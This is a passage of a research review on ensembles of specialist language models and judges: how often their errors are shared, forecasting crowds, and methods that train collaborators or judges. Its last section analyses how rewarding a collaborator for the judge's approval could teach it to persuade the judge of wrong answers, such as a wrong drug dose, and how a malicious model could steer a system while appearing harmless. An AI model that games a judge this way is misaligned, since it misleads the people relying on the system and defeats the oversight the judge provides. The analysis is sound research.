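| Three Ministral models and three based on Phi-4 | 0.391 |
| Six Ministral models and three based on Phi-4 | 0.420 |

Models from one base can evidently differ enough for a vote to help. With six voters, adding a second base did no better than adding a second training method. The best system added both a new base and three more voters, so without a group of nine Ministral models for comparison, we can't tell which change helped. When the training data contained no synthetic conversations, the gain from five Ministral voters also shrank to almost nothing (0.315 to 0.319). Whether several bases work better than one is central to this approach, but the evidence is thin. A proper test would fine-tune the same set of specialists twice, once from a single base and once from several, and compare their errors.

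Specialists often learn from answers or rationales written by a stronger model, and they may also learn its errors. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a language model labelled names in text and a smaller model learned from its labels. On test texts, the teacher had also made errors at 79% of the names that the smaller model missed and 55% of the names that the smaller model put in the wrong category. Some of this overlap would probably occur even if the smaller model had not learned from the teacher, because some names are hard for every model.

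*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model on a stronger model's medical reasoning made its answers more accurate but increased the factual errors in its reasoning steps, especially where it weighed possible diagnoses. A judge reading those steps would see more false statements, although the experiment did not include such a judge.

A teacher may also pass on traits that do not appear in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for cats, then trained a student on the teacher's responses to unrelated queries. The student could acquire the preference, most consistently when both came from the same model. Researchers disagree about when this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to adapter training, while experiments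 in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) produced it without shared starting weights or architecture. These findings concern preferences, and factual misconceptions may not transfer in the same way.

Student models copy only some of their teachers' errors. Goel and colleagues trained stronger student models on labels from weaker teachers across 15 language tasks. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the student got right when trained on true labels, the student trained on the teacher's labels still answered 71.9% correctly.

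**Wrong labels in shared data.** In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), wrong labels harmed fine-tuned models more than spelling or grammar mistakes did, for every model and task. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a sharp drop in GPT-4o's performance when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. But these results show how far each model's accuracy falls, not whether two models trained on the same bad labels fail on the same questions. Random label mistakes might affect each model differently, but a consistent mistake, such as giving a single dose wherever a question asks for a daily total, would probably teach every specialist the same error. If the test questions came from the same source, their answer key might contain the mistake too, and the specialists would score well for repeating it.

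A judge can pick up an error from its collaborators just by reading it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into a conversation and compared each model's accuracy on each question with its accuracy when it saw none. For GPT-4.1 the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.13 after two wrong answers), so answering a question reliably when it saw no wrong answers gave it little protection. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose own knowledge protected them better. The wrong answers appeared as the model's own earlier replies or as a user's suggestion, and a judge that knows it is reading other models' work may be more careful. The experiments with altered rationales and the agents that deferred to weaker specialists, both described earlier, are more direct evidence that a judge can pick up errors this way.

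### Model crowds in forecasting

Forecasting is a cleaner test of shared error, because a model cannot have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training ended. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 general models for the probability that statements from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, would turn out true. The models could not search the web, and no judge read their reasoning. The main test used 94 questions resolved after every model's training had ended. Douven compared simple averaging with two methods trained on 160 earlier questions to combine the forecasts: logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and a small neural network.

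The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Method | Brier score | Forecasts on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.313 | 51.1% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% |

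Both learned methods beat every individual model, but every individual model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and only logistic regression beat that constant. Logistic regression beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its gain came from large improvements on some of them. Part of the gain may come from making forecasts closer to 50%, since a forecast of 95% for a false statement adds 0.90 to the total penalty, while a forecast of 60% adds only 0.36. This cannot explain the whole gain, because logistic regression was also better at giving true statements higher probabilities than false ones.

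Douven found that a model's weight in the regression correlated with how much its errors differed from the other models' (0.48), but hardly with its accuracy (−0.08). With 15 models, the correlation of 0.48 could still be due to chance. Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. A zero-shot judge can't learn such a pattern because it has no record of the models' past errors.

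Older questions inflated the models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 69.9% of questions resolved before its training ended and 44.2% of those resolved later. The average of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of ten larger commercial models on the original 208 questions, but only 8.9% worse on the 94 clean questions. An ensemble can therefore score well on old questions because its members' training data included the outcomes, and its members may agree because they were trained on the same news. Published exam questions could inflate the scores of an ensemble of medical or legal specialist models in the same way.

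The market did better than the models on the 208 questions. Its prices in August 2025 scored 0.132, where lower is better, and the models' average scored 0.266. This comparison favours the market, because about three quarters of the questions had already been resolved by then and their last prices were close to the outcomes. A fairer comparison uses the three OpenAI models, whose training ended in September 2024, when 181 of the questions were still open. The market scored 0.204 at that date, and the models scored between 0.328 and 0.347. Douven attributes the market's advantage to traders, who choose questions they know about, bet repeatedly, and respond to news and to one another. Each model answered once, alone, from what it had learned in training, as collaborators in the present arrangement do.

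### What can imitate a shared bias

A survey of existing models shows that their errors coincide, but not why they do. Goel and colleagues note that establishing cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The next section covers training collaborating models to differ, which is a step toward this.

The main alternative explanation for shared errors is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones correctly, and half the questions are hard. Within each half, the models err independently and spread their errors evenly over three wrong options. Each model is 70% accurate overall. Both fail on 15.3% of questions, compared with the 9% expected under independence, and κ is 0.17, although the models share no misconception. Kim and colleagues'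 measure would be exactly one third, the chance level, because it depends only on which wrong answers the models choose. But that measure rises when a question has one tempting wrong option, which might attract any reader.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation between models' errors disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, this method can hide a real shared bias. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated, because any question they all failed counted as hard. Their correlation reappeared once the data included models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also proved that a statistical model with enough hidden properties for each question can explain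 any pattern of shared errors as independent, so the data alone cannot show whether the errors are independent.

One solution is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli measured it by the disagreement among 100 people who labelled each item, which explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main test. However, the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for a language model.

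A survey can also record a shared error when several models give the true answer and the answer key is wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the models' average error per item by 5.3%, so the key was not the main cause there. Mistakes in the key could matter more when shared errors are rare. A few would noticeably change Chen's count of 17 problems that every model failed. Kohli's key is the majority opinion of the human labellers, so some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings of the sentence.

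The test procedure can itself add correlations among errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a preference for certain answer letters looked like missing knowledge shared across questions. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters. It came mainly from one very small model.

These explanations matter less for the system's current accuracy than for deciding how to improve it. Replacing a collaborator may correct a misconception that the models inherited from a common base, but it will not help with a question that no available model can answer.

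### What to measure before trusting agreement

A builder needs a few hundred recent, unpublished questions from the intended use, with carefully checked answers. Each collaborator and the judge should answer them alone. The builder can then count how often every collaborator is wrong, how often a correct answer is outnumbered, how often a unanimous answer is wrong, and how often the judge, answering alone, makes the same mistake as the collaborators. The last count shows whether the judge can act as a check on the collaborators.

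The number of questions that every model fails limits what selection can gain. In one of Chen's tests, all 15 models failed the same 6 of 200 questions, and the best model scored 85%. The 95% interval for the shared failure rate runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, so perfect selection would add between about 9 and 14 points. An actual selector can gain less. On another set of questions, where perfect selection would have added 4.4 points, a language model that picked one of the 15 models for each question always picked the one with the best overall score, so it gained nothing over that model.

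The test should also use the same answer format as the real system. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions. With options, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly, which makes coverage look better than it is.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the check reveals 6 of the 10 shared errors. The other 4 look like confident agreement on the truth. Specialists that have all thoroughly learned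 the same misconception would contradict themselves least, so finding few contradictions is weak evidence that their agreement is reliable.

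## Experiments that train the collaborators or the judge

After measuring how often the collaborators share errors and how often the judge chooses badly, a developer can train either one to improve it. Most of the methods below need many questions with known answers, and a trained judge is no longer zero-shot.

### Rationales that lead to the right answer

A model fine-tuned to imitate example rationales can learn to write fluently without learning the step that matters. *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called COALITION that instead favours whichever rationale makes the correct answer more likely.

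They fine-tune two copies of a small model on different random halves of a general training set, so that the copies behave differently. Both copies write a rationale for each question, and then each copy revises both rationales. Another version of the model reads the question q with a rationale r and calculates P(a | q, r), the probability it gives to the correct answer a. Training then makes the copies more likely to write the rationale with the higher probability and less likely to write the other. The method uses a pair of rationales only if the better one helps:

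P(a | q, r) > P(a | q).

Suppose that in the dosage example, the reading model gives 1,200 mg a probability of 30% without a rationale. A rationale that counts four doses raises this to 80%, and one that counts only one dose lowers it to 10%. Training favours the rationale that counts four doses. If the better rationale had resulted in a probability of only 25%, the method would have discarded the pair.

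COALITION uses a small trained classifier, not a judge that compares finished rationales, to pick which copy of the model writes the rationale and which copy revises it. Llama-3-8B, without training for the task, then reads the question and this one rationale and answers. On school math problems, it scored 75.9% without a rationale, 62.4% with one from ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 81.1% with one from COALITION. On the other four tests, COALITION's rationales raised scores by 4.8 to 5.9 points over no rationale. Training the models that write rationales can therefore help an untrained reader, although this reader never had to choose between conflicting rationales.

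The math score fell to 71.7% when Patnaik and colleagues sampled all the rationales from a single model during training instead of using two different copies. Revision also worked better when one copy revised the other's rationale (79.5–79.9%) than when it revised its own (77.2–77.4%). In one example, the task was to find an employee's annual salary after several raises. One copy correctly found the new monthly salary, $780, but stopped there. When it revised its own rationale, it multiplied by twelve but got the raises wrong. The other copy revised the same rationale and reached the correct answer, $9,360, even though its own first attempt had also failed.

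Three months later, the same team's *Learning Together to Perform Better* (Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced COLLATE, which extends the preference step to any number of copies. This step favours the rationale that makes the correct answer most likely over the one that makes it least likely. The main tests used two copies, and using three gave better results. COLLATE has no revision step or classifier. Only one copy writes rationales after training, so the others help train it but don't take part in answering. The model that reads its rationales is also fine-tuned. With an older 7-billion-parameter model in both roles, accuracy on the math problems was 53.5%, compared with 38.4% when the rationales came from a version without this training.

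People who compared pairs of COLLATE's rationales agreed with the probability-based choice in 84% of cases. However, a rationale can raise the probability of the right answer just by stating it after faulty steps, and a judge that checks the steps might reject that rationale.

### Revising answers separately

Letting collaborators revise their answers can make each collaborator more accurate but the group less useful. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, so a majority vote scores 78.4%. If they all read the same feedback, each might improve to 75% but end up making the same mistakes as the others. If they then always agreed, the vote would score only 75%.

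In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by keeping each team's feedback separate. They train three teams from one small base model. Each team has an Actor that answers and a Critic that comments. One team solves the question directly, one grounds its answer in relevant facts, and one checks the alternatives. Each Actor revises its answer four times in response to its own Critic, and no team sees another's text. A program then takes a majority vote of the three final answers, without a judge.

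To train a Critic, Ren and colleagues sample ten revised answers for each possible comment and score the comment by the share of those answers that are correct. They use a pair of comments only if their scores differ by at least 0.6, or six correct answers out of ten.

The three teams' vote averaged 76.3% across five base models and five tests, compared with 74.5% for one ordinary Actor–Critic team trained on the same questions. Individually, the specialised teams averaged 74.4%, no better than the ordinary team, so the gain came from voting. A vote among three ordinary teams might have done as well. SEPAL also uses three times as many model calls as one team. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare private feedback with shared feedback, so the results don't show that separating the teams kept their errors different.

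The evidence on revision is clearer. With the same trained models, the vote scored 72.6% before any feedback, 75.9% after one revision and 76.3% after four. The last three revisions raised the share of votes that had changed from wrong to right since the start by 1.3 percentage points, and the share that had changed from right to wrong by 0.9. Most of the benefit didn't depend on training the Critic. Adding an untrained Critic to the fine-tuned Actors raised accuracy by 3.4 points, and training the Critic added only 0.6.

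On 86.1% of questions, at least one team was right, and the vote chose the right answer on 88.6% of those. A judge that can only select one of the three answers would have to beat that rate to justify replacing the vote.

Another approach trains every member on the whole system's answers. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, repeated this for several rounds with a pool of three fine-tuned specialists and a pool of general models. The systems used routing, debate or merging, and none was a plain zero-shot judge. Individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the systems by 14.9%. Learning from a shared teacher may make the members more alike, so in one version each model also trained on its own answers and the strongest member's. This version did 4.67% better than training on the system's answers alone,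 but the gain may come from the strongest member's answers rather than from keeping the members varied.

### Rewarding a model for the system's result

After finding that solo scores are a poor guide to a model's contribution, Feng and colleagues tried to train for that contribution directly in *Compositional RL*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score normally depends on the model's own answer, but here it depends on the final answer of the system the model works in.

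The goal is to maximise the trained model's leave-one-out contribution. Measuring this appears to require running the system again without the model on every question. Let b be the smaller system's average score on one question. The full system answers the question K times and receives scores R₁ to R_K, so the reward for run j is R_j − b.

The training method compares each reward with the average for the same question. The difference is called the group-relative advantage:

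A_j = (R_j − b) − (1/K) Σ (R_l − b)

= R_j − b − (1/K) Σ R_l + b

= R_j − (1/K) Σ R_l.

The sum is over all K runs. The baseline b is the same for every run, so it cancels and doesn't need to be measured. Suppose the full system is right in six of eight runs and b is 0.5. The rewards are then 0.5 for a correct run and −0.5 for a wrong one, their average is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.25 and −0.75. Without the baseline, the rewards are 1 and 0 and their average is 0.75, which gives the same advantages. The method then divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which changes their size but doesn't depend on b.

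When the other models stay fixed, training for contribution is the same as training for the system's accuracy. But if the system is right in all eight runs, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question, even if its own answer was wrong each time.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B alongside three larger, fixed general models. They used eight tests, including graduate-level science questions and writing fast GPU code, and three system designs. One design was multi-round debate, and another was SLM-MUX, which samples several answers from each model and picks a final one. The third was a version of LLM-Blender in which an untrained model ranks complete responses and a fuser combines the top three. This is close to a zero-shot judge that reads rationales, but the trained model could have more than one role, so training may have improved the combining as well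 as the model's own candidate response.

The table gives the system's average score out of 100 with each version of the Qwen model. The third row shows the better of two methods that rewarded Qwen for its own answers.

| Version of the Qwen model | LLM-Blender | Debate | SLM-MUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Untrained, with a prompt describing the system | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
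| Rewarded for its own answers | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Rewarded for the system's answers | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 |

Rewarding the system's answers produced the strongest collaborator in 21 of the 24 combinations of design and test, with average gains of 4.0 to 5.4 points. It beat the untrained model in all 24. The whole 95% interval was above the untrained model's score in only 11, but the average gain was clear for each design. These intervals account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Describing the system in the prompt achieved much of the gain from solo training and required almost no extra resources.

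Part of the improvement came from making Qwen a better model. Its average solo score rose by 5.3 points, and its solo score on the graduate science questions rose from 68.7% to 88.9%, slightly above the 87.9% of the LLM-Blender system that contained it. The best evidence that the method did more than improve Qwen's solo performance comes from SLM-MUX. The Qwen version trained with SLM-MUX averaged 52.3 on its own, about the same as the two solo-trained versions (52.6 and 52.0), but SLM-MUX scored 64.6 with that version, compared with 60.3 and 61.0 with the solo-trained ones.

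The share of questions that Qwen got right alone but the system got wrong also fell, from 4.7% to 4.0% with LLM-Blender and by more in the other two designs. Training changed the length of responses too. On one chemistry question, the untrained model wrote 34,350 characters and got the answer wrong, while the trained model wrote 4,059 and got it right. Shorter responses may be easier for the fuser to use.

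### How solo training can hurt the system

Rewarding Qwen for its own answers usually helped the system too, in 19 of the 24 combinations with one method and 21 with the other. Some exceptions were large. On a multilingual knowledge test, one method raised Qwen's solo score from 75.8% to 82.0% but lowered the SLM-MUX system's score from 85.6% to 82.0%.

Solo training can raise a model's own score while lowering the system's. Suppose that, on a test of 100 questions, training lets a model answer ten more correctly, but the system already got those ten right because the model's collaborators knew them. Training also makes the model fail on four questions that only it could answer before. Its solo score rises by 6 points, and the system's falls by 4. Another possible explanation is that training makes the model's wrong answers more consistent or confident, so the system picks them more often.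 Feng and colleagues did not establish which explanation applies.

Solo training did the most damage on a set of olympiad problems that Qwen had not trained on, where it lowered the LLM-Blender system's score by 20 and 25 points. Training on the system's answers raised the score by 7.5 points. The set had only 40 problems, so the losses were eight and ten problems and the gain was three.

The problem remained with stronger collaborators. When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the three larger models, training Qwen on the system's answers raised the score for graphics code from 17.4 to 25.4. The same training raised the score on a gene-ranking task from 4.4 to 5.5, while the solo-trained versions lowered it to 3.3 and 2.6.

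### Training the judge on easy and hard pools

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained the judge instead. Their judge, AggLM, reads eight complete solutions to a math problem and writes its own, correcting mistakes and combining useful steps. A program gives AggLM a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. This reward is called verifiable because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the solution.

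The judge and the candidate answers both came from Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, so the candidates were repeated attempts by one model rather than answers from fine-tuned specialists. Zhao and colleagues called a pool of answers easy if its most common answer was right and hard if it was wrong. The full collection had 2.7 easy pools for every hard one, so a judge that always copied the majority would have earned the reward 73% of the time. With only hard pools, copying the majority never earns the reward, but correct answers are so rare that the judge has few successes to learn from.

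They trained the judge on several mixtures of hard and easy pools and tested each version on 120 problems from four contests. Averaged over the contests, the judge scored 41.5% before training, 41.7% after training on only the hard pools, and 43.0% after training on all the pools, hard and easy. Training on all the hard pools and half as many easy ones gave 46.5%. Even one easy pool for every twenty hard ones gave 45.7%.

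The next table compares the trained judge with other methods, again averaged over the four contests. The reward model is a separate 72-billion-parameter model that scores each solution, and the highest-scoring one is chosen. The untrained judge is the zero-shot comparison and uses the same model and prompt as AggLM.

| Method | Candidates from Qwen3-1.7B | Candidates from Qwen3-8B | Candidates from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning mode |
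|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 33.0% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 65.3% | 12.4% |
| Reward model | 37.1% | 58.6% | 16.0% |
| Untrained judge | 41.5% | 65.7% | 18.7% |
| Trained judge | 46.5% | 68.9% | 19.9% |
| Coverage | 54.7% | 74.1% | 21.9% |

Training took the judge from slightly worse than voting to 4.1 points better. Its gains over voting were largest when the candidates disagreed most. When many agreed, it did about as well as the vote, so it seems to have learned when to follow a majority, which many of the untrained judges in earlier sections did badly. It also improved on the answers of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than itself.

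The last column suggests that training didn't stop the judge from being misled by poor candidates. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 33.0% when it solved the problems alone in reasoning mode, but the trained judge scored only 19.9% with the weakest candidates. If the judge was also using its reasoning mode, it would have done much better by ignoring the candidates and solving the problems itself.

AggLM's training set contained 446,220 pools built from about 40,000 problems with known answers. Many specialist fields have no comparable set of problems with known answers, and an answer key for legal or medical questions costs far more to produce than one for contest mathematics.

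### When the collaborators change

A trained judge may become less accurate when an operator replaces a collaborator. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well trained judges perform after such a change. The judges read two complete responses from the same general model and picked the correct one. The responses came from older models that solved 17–26% of the math problems and newer models that solved 42–50%.

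Every judge trained on the weaker models' responses was less accurate on the stronger models' responses. The training data was part of the reason, though the stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. When Singh and colleagues trained other judges on the stronger models' responses, these always did better than the old judges on the same test, by as much as 7.6 points.

The reverse change, from strong responses to weak ones, caused less trouble. Judges trained on strong responses were nearly as good on weak ones as judges trained on weak responses, and sometimes better. For two of the three models tested, continuing to train an old judge on the new responses worked about as well as training from scratch.

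Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new responses to questions from their training. Testing a trained judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new ones.

AggLM's results are somewhat more encouraging. Although it trained only on solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it beat its untrained version on solutions from the 8-billion-parameter one. But its advantage shrank from 5.1 points to 3.2, and both models belong to the same family, so specialists from different developers would be a bigger change. Singh and colleagues compare trained judges only with each other, so their results don't show whether an outdated judge becomes worse than a zero-shot one.

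### Rewarding a collaborator for the judge's approval

The reward Feng and colleagues use depends on an answer key. For questions without one, such as requests for legal advice, a developer might reward a collaborator whenever the judge picks its candidate. This could train the collaborator to persuade the judge whether or not its answer is right.

Suppose a collaborator attempts the dosage question four times during training, and the correct answer is 1,200 mg. The table shows the reward for each attempt under three rules.

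| Collaborator's candidate | System's answer | Own answer correct | System's answer correct | Judge picks this candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 mg, clearly explained | 1,200 mg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,200 mg, explained as "300 × 4" | 300 mg | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 mg, with a persuasive medical reason | 300 mg | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 mg, poorly explained | 1,200 mg | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule gives an average reward of 0.5, so every attempt has an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5. Rewarding the judge's choice encourages the persuasive wrong answer as strongly as the clear correct one. Rewarding the system's answer discourages the persuasive wrong answer, but it also rewards a wrong answer that the judge does not choose. If the reward depends on the collaborator's own answer, the quality of its explanation has no effect.

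This concern is inferred from how the rewards work, because none of these experiments rewarded a collaborator for winning a judge's verdict. The earlier persuasion experiments make it plausible, but the persuading models were instructed to argue for a falsehood and had not learned to do so from a reward.

The nearest direct evidence comes from COALITION and COLLATE. Patnaik and colleagues chose the preferred rationales by a model's ratings instead of by how much they raised the probability of the correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.0 points for COALITION and 5.9 points for COLLATE, so training on a model's ratings produced less useful rationales than training on the known answer. This doesn't show that the rationales were more persuasive, because small models may simply give poor ratings, and Patnaik and colleagues did not measure how often the rationales misled a reader.

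Even rewarding collaborators for the system's correct answers could encourage some persuasion. Suppose a more forceful style makes the judge switch to a collaborator's answer on 20 more questions, and the switch corrects 15 answers and spoils 5. The system gains a net 10 correct answers, so training would favour the style even though it also makes the collaborator's mistakes more convincing. The same style would do harm on questions where the collaborator is usually wrong. Feng and colleagues raise a related concern that a malicious model trained this way could steer a system towards harm while appearing harmless on its own.

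An experiment could test this by training copies of one specialist under each of the three rules, then giving their candidates to a zero-shot judge on new questions with known answers. It would mainly measure how often the judge accepts a wrong answer from each copy when a correct one is in the pool. The test should include a judge that was not used in training, because a collaborator might learn to exploit the weaknesses of one particular judge.
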